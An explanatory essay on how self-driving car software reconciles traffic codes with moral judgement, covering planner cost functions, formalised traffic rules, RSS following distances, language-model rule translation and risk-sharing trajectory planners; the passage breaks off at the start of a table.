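# Traffic law and moral rules in self-driving car software: where they conflict and whether human judgement can reconcile them

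## How a self-driving car chooses a manoeuvre, and where law and morals enter

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. It does this with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all of the driving in the conditions their makers designed them for, such as the streets of one city. The most familiar example is the robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, runs a large fleet of robotaxis and reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

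A self-driving car has to follow the traffic code, the written rules of the road such as speed limits and lane rules. Its developers also have to settle questions that most people would call moral, such as how much risk to impose on a cyclist to save a passenger time. Usually the lawful way to drive is also the decent way. When the two conflict, a human driver improvises, but the developers have to decide beforehand for every car in the fleet.

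The problem can arise on an ordinary street. A robotaxi is driving along a road with one lane each way, divided by a solid double yellow line. A delivery van is double-parked ahead, with its hazard lights on and no driver inside. The opposite lane looks empty, though the van hides part of it. The robotaxi can wait, possibly for a long time, or cross the line to go round the van.

### From sensors to steering

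Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five stages in a conventional ADS: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into objects: a van, a painted line, a woman on the pavement. Prediction software estimates what each will do next. The planning stage chooses a path, and the control stage turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. An error in one stage affects the stages after it. If perception software misclassifies the parked van as one queuing at a light, the robotaxi will wait behind it indefinitely, and the planning stage will never evaluate crossing the yellow line.

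*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) separates planning into choosing the route to the destination, choosing a behaviour (follow, change lane, yield), and choosing the exact short-term path. The motion planner is the software that compares possible paths and speeds for the next several seconds and picks one. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, put its horizon at about ten seconds.

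*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from Karlsruhe that combines two planners, one that follows hand-written rules and one that learned from driving data. The rule-based planner considers fifteen candidate paths, which combine five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, with three positions across the lane. Traffic law therefore limits its options before it compares them, because no candidate has a target speed above the limit. Each planner then proposes its best path. A verifier rejects any path on which it predicts an at-fault collision within two seconds, and a scoring formula chooses between the remaining paths. If neither path remains, the car brakes hard in a straight line. In 1,118 simulated scenes, the full system had 16 at-fault collisions, compared with 40 without the verifier.

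In many newer "end-to-end" systems, a single neural network turns sensor data into a path. These systems often still generate several candidate paths and choose among them. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) builds on a network that proposes several paths and predicts multiple quality scores for each. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes scorers that can rate a path by its closeness to human driving, by safety measures or by adherence to traffic rules.

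Waymo's design sits between the two. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths, and a separate onboard layer that validates those paths. The company's later account adds that this layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a backstop. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial reason to think so. A separate check does at least give engineers a definite place to write a traffic rule, whereas in a single network the rule exists only as learned behaviour that training may or may not have produced.

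### Constraints, costs and the choices inside them

Engineers give a planner its priorities in two main forms. A hard constraint is a condition that a path must meet whatever it costs. A cost function is a formula that scores each possible path so that the planner can choose the lowest score. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a small example, for a car that should follow a line down the middle of its lane:

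J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's distance from the line at moment i, δ is the steering angle and J is the total cost. The first term grows when the car strays from the line, and the second when it steers abruptly. Raising the weight C₂ makes the car steer more gently but lets it drift a little further from the line. Somebody has to choose C₁ and C₂, because the mathematics doesn't determine the right values.

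Gerdes and Thornton, both engineers at Stanford, note that a cost function resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and a hard constraint resembles deontology, which holds that some rules bind whatever the outcome. They also simulated a case very close to the van's, in which an obstacle blocked one lane of a two-lane road. When they made the lane boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed stopped, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. When they instead made the boundaries soft constraints, which a planner may break at a penalty, and changed nothing else, the car went round the obstacle.

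The planner in *Mosaic* scores each path from 0 to 1 and takes the highest, whereas a planner that uses a cost function takes the lowest. Time to collision has weight 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. The planner multiplies the weighted average by several factors, one of which drops from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0 as the distance driven against traffic grows.

Some invented sub-scores show how this would work behind the van. A path that creeps forward, with full marks for safety and comfort but a tenth of the marks for progress, averages 0.68. The gate for lack of progress halves that to 0.34. A path round the van with full marks for everything except some wrong-side driving scores 0.5, so the car chooses it. If the van were a long lorry, the detour might pass the next threshold for wrong-side driving and score 0.

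The paper is about benchmark performance, but its method involves moral choices. A path loses at most half its score for a collision with a stationary object, but can lose all of it for a collision with anything else. The verifier checks only for collisions in which the car would be at fault, so a predicted crash that is someone else's fault passes the check. Many people would dispute that rule. The usual tests would not draw attention to these choices. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the weights for time to collision and progress, the average benchmark score changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100, but a change that small in the average can still reverse the car's decision in a particular street.

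Setting safety margins also involves choices that are easy to miss. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, observes that a car will rarely be certain that the opposite lane is clear. Engineers have to decide in advance whether 98 per cent confidence is enough to cross a double yellow line, or whether the car needs 99.99, and whether the threshold should be lower for avoiding a fallen pedestrian than for avoiding a plastic bag. He also describes a 2014 Google patent in which a car with a lorry on its right and a small car on its left shifts towards the small car. Most drivers do the same without thinking, but if every driverless car did it, risk would move systematically onto people in small cars.

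Morals also enter through the training data, because a planner rewarded for driving like people will copy whatever people do. *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (World Economic Forum, 2018) cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians at crossings as passed white ones, and that Black pedestrians waited a third longer to cross. A fleet can learn that pattern even if nobody at the car company holds a view about race. As the article puts it, "Algorithms become policy." Training by trial and error in simulation, which Waymo also uses, also sets policy, since someone must choose the rewards and penalties.

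### The traffic code is only part of the law

The law covers much more than the traffic code, which complicates any plan to have the software obey the law and leave ethics to legislators. In the United States, each state has its own traffic code, adapted from a model text, the Uniform Vehicle Code. D'Amato and colleagues, a group from Ford and Stanford, stress how much other law applies alongside these codes.

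The largest part of traffic law beyond the specific rules of the road is the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. It applies even to a driver who keeps every written rule, and the Uniform Vehicle Code requires due care towards pedestrians "notwithstanding other provisions". Case law also shapes how the rules apply. In *Leming v. Texas*, the state's highest criminal court explained that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed. Courts can also be strict, and one in Florida held that parking more than twelve inches from the kerb was reason enough for a police stop. Police discretion matters in practice, since officers ignore or never see most breaches. A driver who is charged may have an excuse, above all the necessity defence, which covers a breach that was the only reasonable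 way to avoid a greater harm.

Gerdes, who co-wrote the Ford paper, argues in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist, with nothing coming, may have violated the traffic code "but it hasn't broken the law". On this view, most of the apparent conflict between law and morals disappears when one considers the law as a whole rather than the traffic code alone.

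That seems largely right for emergencies, although a judge or jury decides afterwards whether the excuse holds. It helps much less with the van, because nobody is in danger, so there is no collision to avoid and no necessity to plead. D'Amato and colleagues concede that strict compliance may reduce mobility, and they advise developers who think a rule is pointless to take it up with regulators. Police discretion is also an awkward basis for the software, because an officer who overlooks a breach is judging one driver, while a fleet would repeat that breach thousands of times by design.

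### Five forms of the gap

The traffic code and moral judgement can part company in five ways.

- The code forbids what morality requires. A pedestrian steps out, braking alone will not save her, and the only way past is over a solid line into an empty lane.
- The code permits what morality condemns. Goodall imagines software that sets its distance from pedestrians by the size of past injury settlements, and so leaves people in poor districts less room. Such a car could keep to every lane rule.
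- The code is vague. The Uniform Vehicle Code requires a vehicle to stay in its lane "as nearly as practicable", an open-textured term, which is a legal word whose application needs judgement.
- The code is silent. It has next to nothing on how to behave when a collision is unavoidable, and yet, as Gerdes remarks, the car will do something whether or not anyone designed it.
- The code is clear but almost nobody follows it. Traffic on American highways commonly runs above the limit, and Google's early cars got into difficulty at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to come to a halt.

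The van belongs under more than one of these, depending on where it has parked. In California, where there are double solid yellow lines, a driver "shall not drive to the left of the lines" except as the section permits (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). The exceptions in FindLaw's copy include turning across the lines, but a robotaxi passing a van is not turning, so on a literal reading it must wait. Other codes are merely vague about this case, because they let drivers cross to avoid a "hazard or obstruction". D'Amato and colleagues think an ADS may treat a double-parked vehicle as one when it is reasonably safe to pass.

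Custom clearly allows drivers to cross the line to pass a double-parked vehicle. Gerdes and Thornton note that city drivers do this rather than wait for the vehicle's driver to return.

The moral answer is less clear than the legal one. Waiting delays the passenger and everyone behind, and may tempt one of them to overtake more dangerously. Crossing puts some risk on anyone coming the other way, who gains nothing from it. If the view ahead is good, most people would probably say the car should cross. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) offer some support for that guess in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They showed 18 specialists an automated car stuck behind a slow cyclist at a double yellow line, with the opposite lane empty. Only the legal specialist said that the car should stay behind. Several others said that it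 should overtake, treating safety as a fixed requirement and the traffic rule as conditional. The study is small, and its scenario differs from the van's because a cyclist keeps moving and hides less of the road.

Expert opinion has also changed. In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating collision avoidance as a firm rule and traffic laws as factors to weigh against other goals, in which case the robotaxi would drive round the van. By 2022 Gerdes and his Ford colleagues wanted cars to follow explicit traffic rules unless a collision was imminent, in which case the robotaxi would wait if it were in California.

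### The intuition layer

Goodall argues that the law assumes a person of good judgement, who knows when to disregard its letter to honour its spirit. "Intuition layer" is a descriptive term for a component, either human or trained on human judgement, that would substitute for that person. The ADS would consult it when legal and moral rules conflict or are unclear. The layer would handle cases that a rulebook, a set of driving rules with a fixed priority order, does not settle.

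Human judgement can enter in two ways. The car can run software that has learned from human judgements, or a person at a distance can give a driverless vehicle information or advice without steering it, which the industry calls remote assistance. D'Amato and colleagues allow for both when they write that developers may program the interpretation of an ambiguous rule or bring in humans to interpret it.

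Waymo already has something partly similar to the software version. Its vision-language model, which reasons about camera images in words, can flag a burning vehicle ahead as a reason to turn round even though the lane is clear. Waymo also reports that such models are too slow for real-time control. This hardly matters behind the van, since the robotaxi can stand still while a model or a person works out what to do. But a car at 30 miles an hour covers more than 13 metres every second, so when a pedestrian steps out, any judgement that could help her must already be built into the constraints and weights.

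## Translating traffic law into rules a computer can check

Before a motion planner can treat a traffic rule as a constraint, someone has to turn the rule into a condition that the car can evaluate as true or false from its measurements. But legislators write for people who already know what a lane is, what overtaking involves and when a rule is irrelevant. Researchers have usually translated only a few rules at a time, and *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalised rules in the literature.

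### From a sentence of law to a monitor

The rule on following distance on Chinese expressways is a good place to start because the law includes numbers. In *No driver, No Regulation?*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built software that monitors a car's driving and reports breaches as they happen. They identified 25 articles in China's national road safety regulation about how motor vehicles should drive, and split them into more than 90 clauses.

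The first step is to pick a provision, in this case Article 80. Above 100 km/h, a driver must stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Below 100 km/h, the driver may shorten the distance "appropriately", but never to less than 50 metres.

The second step is to determine when the provision applies. Yu and colleagues give each article a trigger, a condition that switches the check on. The trigger for Article 80 is that the car is on the main carriageway of an expressway with a vehicle in front of it. Without this trigger, the software would fault cars on city streets for breaking an expressway rule.

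Next, each term has to become a measurable quantity. "Expressway" becomes a road-type code in the car's map. Speed becomes v, the car's forward speed, and distance becomes d, the gap to the nearest vehicle ahead.

The fourth step is to write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G ("always") means that a condition holds at every moment, and U ("until") means that one condition holds until another becomes true. A duty to wait at a red light, for instance, is "stopped U green". Yu and colleagues use metric temporal logic, a version that can also attach time limits. Joined into one formula, their trigger and test for Article 80 read:

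G [ (on expressway ∧ vehicle ahead) → ( (v > 100 km/h ∧ d > 100 m) ∨ (v ≤ 100 km/h ∧ d > 50 m) ) ]

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if … then".

The last step is to run the formula against a trajectory, the record of where a car was and how fast it was going at each moment. Yu and colleagues did this with recordings of Chinese highway traffic. One car was doing 70.24 km/h only 8.12 metres behind the vehicle in front. The trigger is true, the second speed band applies, and the car is almost 42 metres short of the required distance. Some temporal logics return that margin instead of just true or false, as Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) explain in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*. A planner can then treat a small breach differently from a large one.

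Even this easy provision loses some of its meaning in translation, because the formula omits the word "appropriately". A car doing 101 km/h needs a gap of 100 metres, but at 99 km/h it passes the check with 51 metres, and a court might well not call that an appropriate narrowing. The formula also doesn't account for traffic jams. The recordings included congested stretches, where the software counted a great many following-distance breaches by drivers who had little choice. Yu and colleagues suggest adding a module that would cancel some violations in light of the surrounding traffic, though somebody would have to decide which ones.

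Article 82.3 forbids driving on the line between lanes, which, taken literally, would outlaw changing lanes. Yu and colleagues read it as a ban on staying on the line too long, and used the recordings to choose a time limit. Drivers changing lanes overlapped the line for between 0.8 and 8.8 seconds, mostly 1.5 to 3. The team chose six seconds, which 99.92 per cent of the lane changes met. This is a sensible way to find out how people ordinarily drive, but it makes common practice the standard for what is lawful. If the team had set the following distance the same way, from the same congested roads, the rule would probably have allowed tailgating.

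### Putting a number on "reasonable"

Many American traffic codes forbid drivers to follow more closely than is "reasonable and prudent" given speed, traffic and the condition of the road, without specifying a distance. The best-known attempt to turn such language into mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, presents RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care.

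RSS imagines a bad moment. The front car brakes hard. The rear car has not yet reacted and may even be accelerating. Then it brakes too, perhaps rather gently, until it stops. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the cars still do not touch:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

- d_min is the gap between the nose of the rear car and the tail of the front car.
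- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- a_min,brake is the gentlest braking the rear car will then apply.
- a_max,brake is the hardest braking the rear car assumes of the front car.
- The brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at a rate of at least 4 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 15 metres while it responds, plus 1 more because it is accelerating, and reaches 17 m/s. It then needs 17² / (2 × 4) = 36.13 metres to stop, while the front car needs 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.06 metres. The safe distance is therefore 15 + 1 +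 36.13 − 14.06, or about 38 metres.

Drivers often learn to leave a two-second gap, which is 30 metres at this speed. Under the RSS assumptions, this gap is 8 metres too short, and in the imagined emergency the rear car would hit the front one at about 8 m/s (29 km/h).

The safe distance under RSS depends on the parameters chosen, so RSS has no better claim than the two-second rule to be the true meaning of "reasonable". If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 5.2 m/s² instead of 4, 30 metres is enough. Halving its response time brings the safe distance down to 26 metres. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 20 metres. Someone still has to judge what is reasonable, but by choosing the parameters instead of the distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to set the parameters. They also note that the harder the braking a car assumes of the vehicle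 ahead, the safer and more timid it becomes, and in the limit it has to treat every moving car as if it were standing still.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove mathematically that a car which responds in the prescribed way whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never run into the car ahead, provided that the car ahead brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. Because the assumption about braking is stated explicitly, critics can also challenge it more easily than a word like "prudent".

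The choice of rule matters more as speed rises. Manas and colleagues mention a German rule of thumb that the following distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading. Researchers have used it to quantify the "sufficient distance" that German law requires drivers to keep. The table compares this rule with the others, using the same RSS parameters as before.

| Rule | Gap at 54 km/h | Gap at 108 km/h |
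|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer reading (Germany) | 27 m | 54 m |
| Two-second gap | 30 m | 60 m |
| RSS | 38 m | 103 m |
| Article 80 (Chinese expressways) | 50 m | 100 m |

At motorway speed, a car running RSS with these values would leave nearly twice the gap that the German rule of thumb asks for, and other drivers would probably keep moving into it. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) also points out that the safe distance on an icy hill differs so much from that on a flat, dry road that few people would want to use a car that always assumed the worst case. The parameters therefore have to vary with the road surface, and the car has to estimate how slippery the road is.

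Germany's traffic code, the StVO, requires a gap "generally" large enough to stop behind the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes how German researchers handled the vague word "generally" by writing two versions of the rule, one to identify driving that certainly complies and one to identify driving that certainly violates it. The second applies only above 10 m/s and outside convoys, for example, because "generally" might excuse a shorter gap in slow traffic. A cautious developer can make the car satisfy the first version, while an enforcement tool uses the second. The software leaves cases that fall between the two versions undecided, and an intuition layer would have to judge them.

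### Exceptions, conflicts and common sense

Following distance is a single rule about two vehicles, but a whole traffic code contains rules that can override each other. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* examines the Dutch code from the standpoint of AI and law, the field that builds computer models of legal reasoning. Traffic law is still hard to formalise, though he considers it one of the easier areas of law because it is short, stable and mostly concrete.

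Traffic law is hard to translate into code partly because it has exceptions that nobody has listed. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids road users to cause danger or impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule addresses, and it also overrides a specific rule whenever following that rule would be dangerous or obstructive. A programmer cannot list all these exceptions in advance.

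Conflicts between rules are easier to handle, because Dutch law resolves most of them itself. For example, traffic lights outrank priority signs, and a police officer's directions outrank both. Prakken shows how to convert such priorities into explicit exceptions. Under the code, drivers must keep right as much as possible, except in a motorway traffic jam, and must obey authorised officials. In the converted version, roughly, a car on a public road must keep to the rightmost lane unless an exception applies. A separate list names the exceptions, such as a motorway jam or an official directing the car elsewhere. An engineer who wants the car to pick the fastest lane in a jam can now point to the clause that allows it.

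Other difficulties come from terms that people apply without thinking. A rule to keep to the side of the road "as much as possible" cannot mean as far as physically possible, or cars would scrape along the kerb. Drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are too close to do so reasonably. They must not cut through a funeral procession, and they must give way to people who move with difficulty. Prakken doubted that cars could recognise such situations, citing a report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and would miss a policeman waving at it. That doubt is much weaker now that Waymo's cars can reason about camera images in words, but better vision does not settle what "reasonably" means.

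Prakken compares three ways to make a car obey traffic law: designing it so that it cannot break the law, enabling it to reason about the law, or training it on examples. He argues that all three need a formal statement of the law, at least to test the car against. He thinks logic can represent the structure of the rules but cannot be used to recognise when a situation calls for a new exception, and that past court cases are too few and too inconsistent to solve this problem. He would prefer government, industry and perhaps insurers to agree on working standards for the law's vague terms, much as the inventors of RSS want for their parameters. He seems to have been too optimistic in seeing no need for a systematic treatment of time, since Yu and colleagues needed one to make sense of the lane-line rule.

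Although he thinks the legal and ethical demands on a car almost coincide, his paper also covers a case like the double-parked van. It lists passing a stationary vehicle where lane changes are forbidden as illegal but socially acceptable when nothing is coming. He concludes that the law should guide a car's behaviour but not wholly govern it. Manas and colleagues describe a later framework that writes some of this flexibility into the rules. Its base rule forbids crossing a solid line, but an exception allows passing a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". That exception might let the robotaxi pass the van, if a double-parked van counts as stalled and "caution" can be defined.

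### Advising the car instead of commanding it

If traffic rules are only guidance, the software that encodes them can advise the car without making the final decision. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) built such a system, RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor), which they describe in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*. They went through all 307 rules of the UK Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic. They left out rules that make no sense for a driverless car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility.

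The car sends RoTRA a context (standard driving or an emergency), a list of its beliefs about the world, and a list of its intentions. RoTRA finds every rule whose context matches and whose listed beliefs and intentions all appear in the car's message. It returns the actions attached to those rules, labelled "must" where the Highway Code states a legal requirement and "should" where it gives advice. In seriously reduced visibility, for instance, the car must use headlights and should use fog lights. When a test car reported clear visibility with its fog lights still on, RoTRA returned instructions to turn the fog lights off, drive with care and attention, show consideration for others, and not drive dangerously.

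The car then decides what to do. Collenette and colleagues separate the advice from the decision for several reasons. Almost any Highway Code rule may give way to a serious ethical reason, so the advice can be one input to a wider decision. A regulator can compare the advice with the car's behaviour without seeing the manufacturer's source code. A car also sometimes ought to do more than the rules require. For example, the Highway Code allows a driver to leave headlights off at night on a lit street, but doing so would alarm other road users.

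McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, had objected that legal reasoning on board a car would take too much computation for split-second decisions. RoTRA answered a query about a red light in about a thousandth of a second on a desktop computer. Much of that speed comes from its simplicity. It does not check whether its instructions conflict or model the Highway Code's hierarchy, in which a police officer outranks a temporary sign. It also assumes that the car's beliefs are correct.

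Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated drivers at a traffic light, behind a slow vehicle and in a right turn across oncoming traffic. One obeyed all the advice. The other, called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "musts" and otherwise drove as fast as it could. Both stopped at red lights, but the "morally bankrupt" driver stayed in the overtaking lane after passing the slow vehicle and turned right in front of oncoming traffic.

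Collenette and colleagues say that the second driver was, strictly speaking, driving legally. This is doubtful on their own account, because British law requires consideration for other road users and RoTRA returns that duty as a "must". The simulated driver broke it because nobody had specified what consideration consists of. McLachlan and colleagues call the underlying problem the "semantic normative gap". Manufacturers have traditionally had to meet precise technical rules, such as those for brakes, while drivers have had vague duties, such as reasonable care. A manufacturer that also supplies the driving software has to meet both.

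### Language models as translators

Writing 313 rules by hand is slow, and legislatures keep changing the law. *TR2MTL* (2024) used language models to draft traffic rules in metric temporal logic, with a person checking the results. Two projects from 2026 automate more of the process.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to translate into Prolog 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line on roads. The prompt told the model to identify who must do what and when, describe the road scene the rule assumes, write the logic, and present the result in a standard format with an explanation. Human graders accepted 15 of the 20 translations. With simpler prompts that included 19 worked examples, the model got 12 right when the rules were in ordinary English and 11 when they were in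 a restricted form of English.

With only 20 rules, a lead of three or four is weak evidence that the method is better. The mistakes are more informative. With one simpler prompt, the model confused "and" with "or" in a rule about lane markings. All three methods failed on two other rules. The first forbids a driver to begin overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do it without crossing the line. The second says that a pedestrian crossing such a road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. The second rule matters for the van because a robotaxi driving around it would appear where a pedestrian is entitled not to expect a car.

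A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But Zin and colleagues also report that the model they tested turned vague terms into labels such as "safe distance" with no number attached, and a newer model would not fix this because the law gives no number. One of the 20 rules allows drivers to cross the line "only in exceptional cases". The graders accepted the four-stage translation of this rule, but even a perfect translation would not let a car determine whether a double-parked van is exceptional. Zin and colleagues also found that the model often lost information about time, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for it, and did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules took priority.

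Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, worked on a larger scale. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and built a catalogue of 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as a T-intersection. A small open language model, Qwen3-8B, assigns tags to each provision, using a short learned prompt for every tag. The system retrieves a provision when all its tags are present in the scene, and the model then lists what the car must and must not do.

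When matching provisions to tags, the system found 95 per cent of the correct tags, but about a quarter of the tags it assigned were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.80, against 0.51 for the best alternative. A wrong tag can stop the system from retrieving a provision that applies. If a provision on roadworks is wrongly tagged for intersections, for example, the system will not retrieve it for roadworks anywhere else.

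To test the final output, Jian and colleagues reduced 5,897 recorded scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags and wrote out the correct requirements by hand. The system scored 0.73 for things the car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, roughly double the best alternatives. These scores measure word overlap with the correct answers rather than legal accuracy, so a requirement can score highly even if it omits an important exception.

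They also used the pipeline to monitor 20 self-driving systems at a Chinese competition, on real roads with simulated traffic. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations. More than half of the systems failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85 per cent made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's findings. This suggests that the translation, though too unreliable to control a car, may already be good enough to detect violations, at least where people can review the results.

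Before these two projects, Manas and colleagues listed several gaps in the field. Nobody had encoded the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and kept it up to date. Nobody could guarantee how a rule-based car would behave when several obscure rules applied in one rare situation, because there are too many combinations to check. A car crossing a border would also have to switch rule sets without error, and there was no common machine-readable format for this. The work by Jian and colleagues partly fills the first gap by covering hundreds of provisions, but its error rates show that accuracy lags behind coverage.

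The survey's strongest concern is about letting a language model interpret the law while the car is driving. Such a model may invent rules or misread exceptions, and engineers cannot yet verify it formally. *SanDRA* (2025) avoids part of the problem by having the model only propose driving decisions, which a separate program checks against formal rules, including the German rule on following distance. Manas and colleagues point to another cautious option, in which legal experts write the rules in restricted English and an ordinary program converts them into temporal logic the same way every time.

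## Moral rules proposed for driving software

Even a traffic code translated perfectly into software would not specify what a car should do in many of the situations where people get hurt. For example, when every position in the lane is lawful, the code does not determine how to divide danger between a cyclist on the car's right and an oncoming driver on its left. Engineers, philosophers and governments have proposed moral rules for such choices, and some of these would also override the code.

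### Harm minimisation

The simplest proposal is to take the path with the least expected harm. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gives a basic formula for it:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here X is a path the car could take, x is a possible outcome of that path, P(x | X) is its probability and s(x) is its severity. The software takes a set of paths with their predicted outcomes and uses f as its cost function.

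In Goodall's example, a car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus swings back but otherwise ends in a severe crash. Suppose a severe crash scores 0.9, a moderate one scores 0.5, and the bus has a 10 per cent chance of swinging back. Driving off the bridge then scores 0.9, squeezing past 0.81 and the head-on crash 0.5, so the car hits the bus. If the bus had more than a 44 per cent chance of swinging back, squeezing past would be the best choice.

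The hard part is defining s, the measure of harm, because someone has to put deaths, injuries and damaged property on one scale and decide whose harm to count. Driving off the bridge hurts only the people in the car, so if the bus is full, counting its passengers could reverse the choice between driving off the bridge and hitting the bus.

Goodall shows that measuring harm by insurance costs, an obvious choice, leads to ugly results. A car that minimised those costs would hit the cheaper of two vehicles. If injury was likely, it would hit the vehicle with the better safety rating, or the motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than the one without. People who had paid for protection would become the preferred targets. More accurate predictions would make this worse. In a crash between two similar cars, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of the same age, and a 70-year-old driver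 is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that recognised faces could use those figures to reduce expected deaths, which Goodall thinks many people would find disturbing. Software that minimises harm therefore also needs a list of facts to ignore, which the formula does not supply.

Absolute rules also cause problems. Goodall points out that a car forbidden to injure anyone might not drive at all, and could not brake sharply because that might give its passengers whiplash.

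Goodall proposed starting with rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury. Where the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, the car should brake and evade. Later, a neural network would learn from people who had scored crashes and near-crashes without time pressure, with the original rules limiting what it could do. This was an early outline of an intuition layer. Goodall also wanted the software to explain its decisions in words, partly because a manufacturer could hide a preference for its cars' passengers inside a neural network, and outsiders might discover it only from years of crash statistics.

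### A planner that shares out risk

A planner that minimises only total harm will put all the danger on one person if that makes the total slightly smaller. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a motion planner that also accounts for who bears the risk. They built it at the Technical University of Munich and published the code.

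The planner generates many candidate paths and calculates a risk for each road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision, p, multiplied by the estimated harm, H. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where everyone will move and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm estimate starts from the sudden change in speed that road user A would suffer in a collision with road user B:

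Δv_A = [ m_B / (m_A + m_B) ] × √( v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α )

H = 1 / ( 1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area) )

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the collision angle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records so that H, which runs from 0 to 1, follows the probability of a serious injury. The constant c_area depends on where the impact lands. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate model from people in vehicles. If a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 m/s and the car's by 0.5 m/s. By leaving out age, sex and property damage, the model supplies part of the list that Goodall's formula lacked.

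The planner uses the highest value of p × H along the path as a person's risk, rather than the sum, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments overlap.

Next, the planner sorts the paths into four levels of validity and considers only those at the best level available. It considers a path above the maximum acceptable risk only if no better path exists, so a car behind a cyclist will stay there if overtaking is too dangerous. The limit must be above zero because a car allowed no risk could never move.

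Among valid paths, the planner chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. If no valid path remains, it considers risk alone. The cost of risk is:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B = Σ R_i / n is the average risk across all n road users.
- J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / [n(n − 1)/2] is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
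- J_M = (max H_i)^γ is the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, adjusted by an exponent γ of at least 1.
- J_R = Σ r_i R_i is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, where r_i runs from 0 to just under 1.
- The w terms are weights.

The car follows the cheapest path for one time step and then plans again.

Suppose a robotaxi is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. It can pass close to the cyclist, or leave more room and move nearer the oncoming car. The probabilities and harms in this table are invented.

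| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
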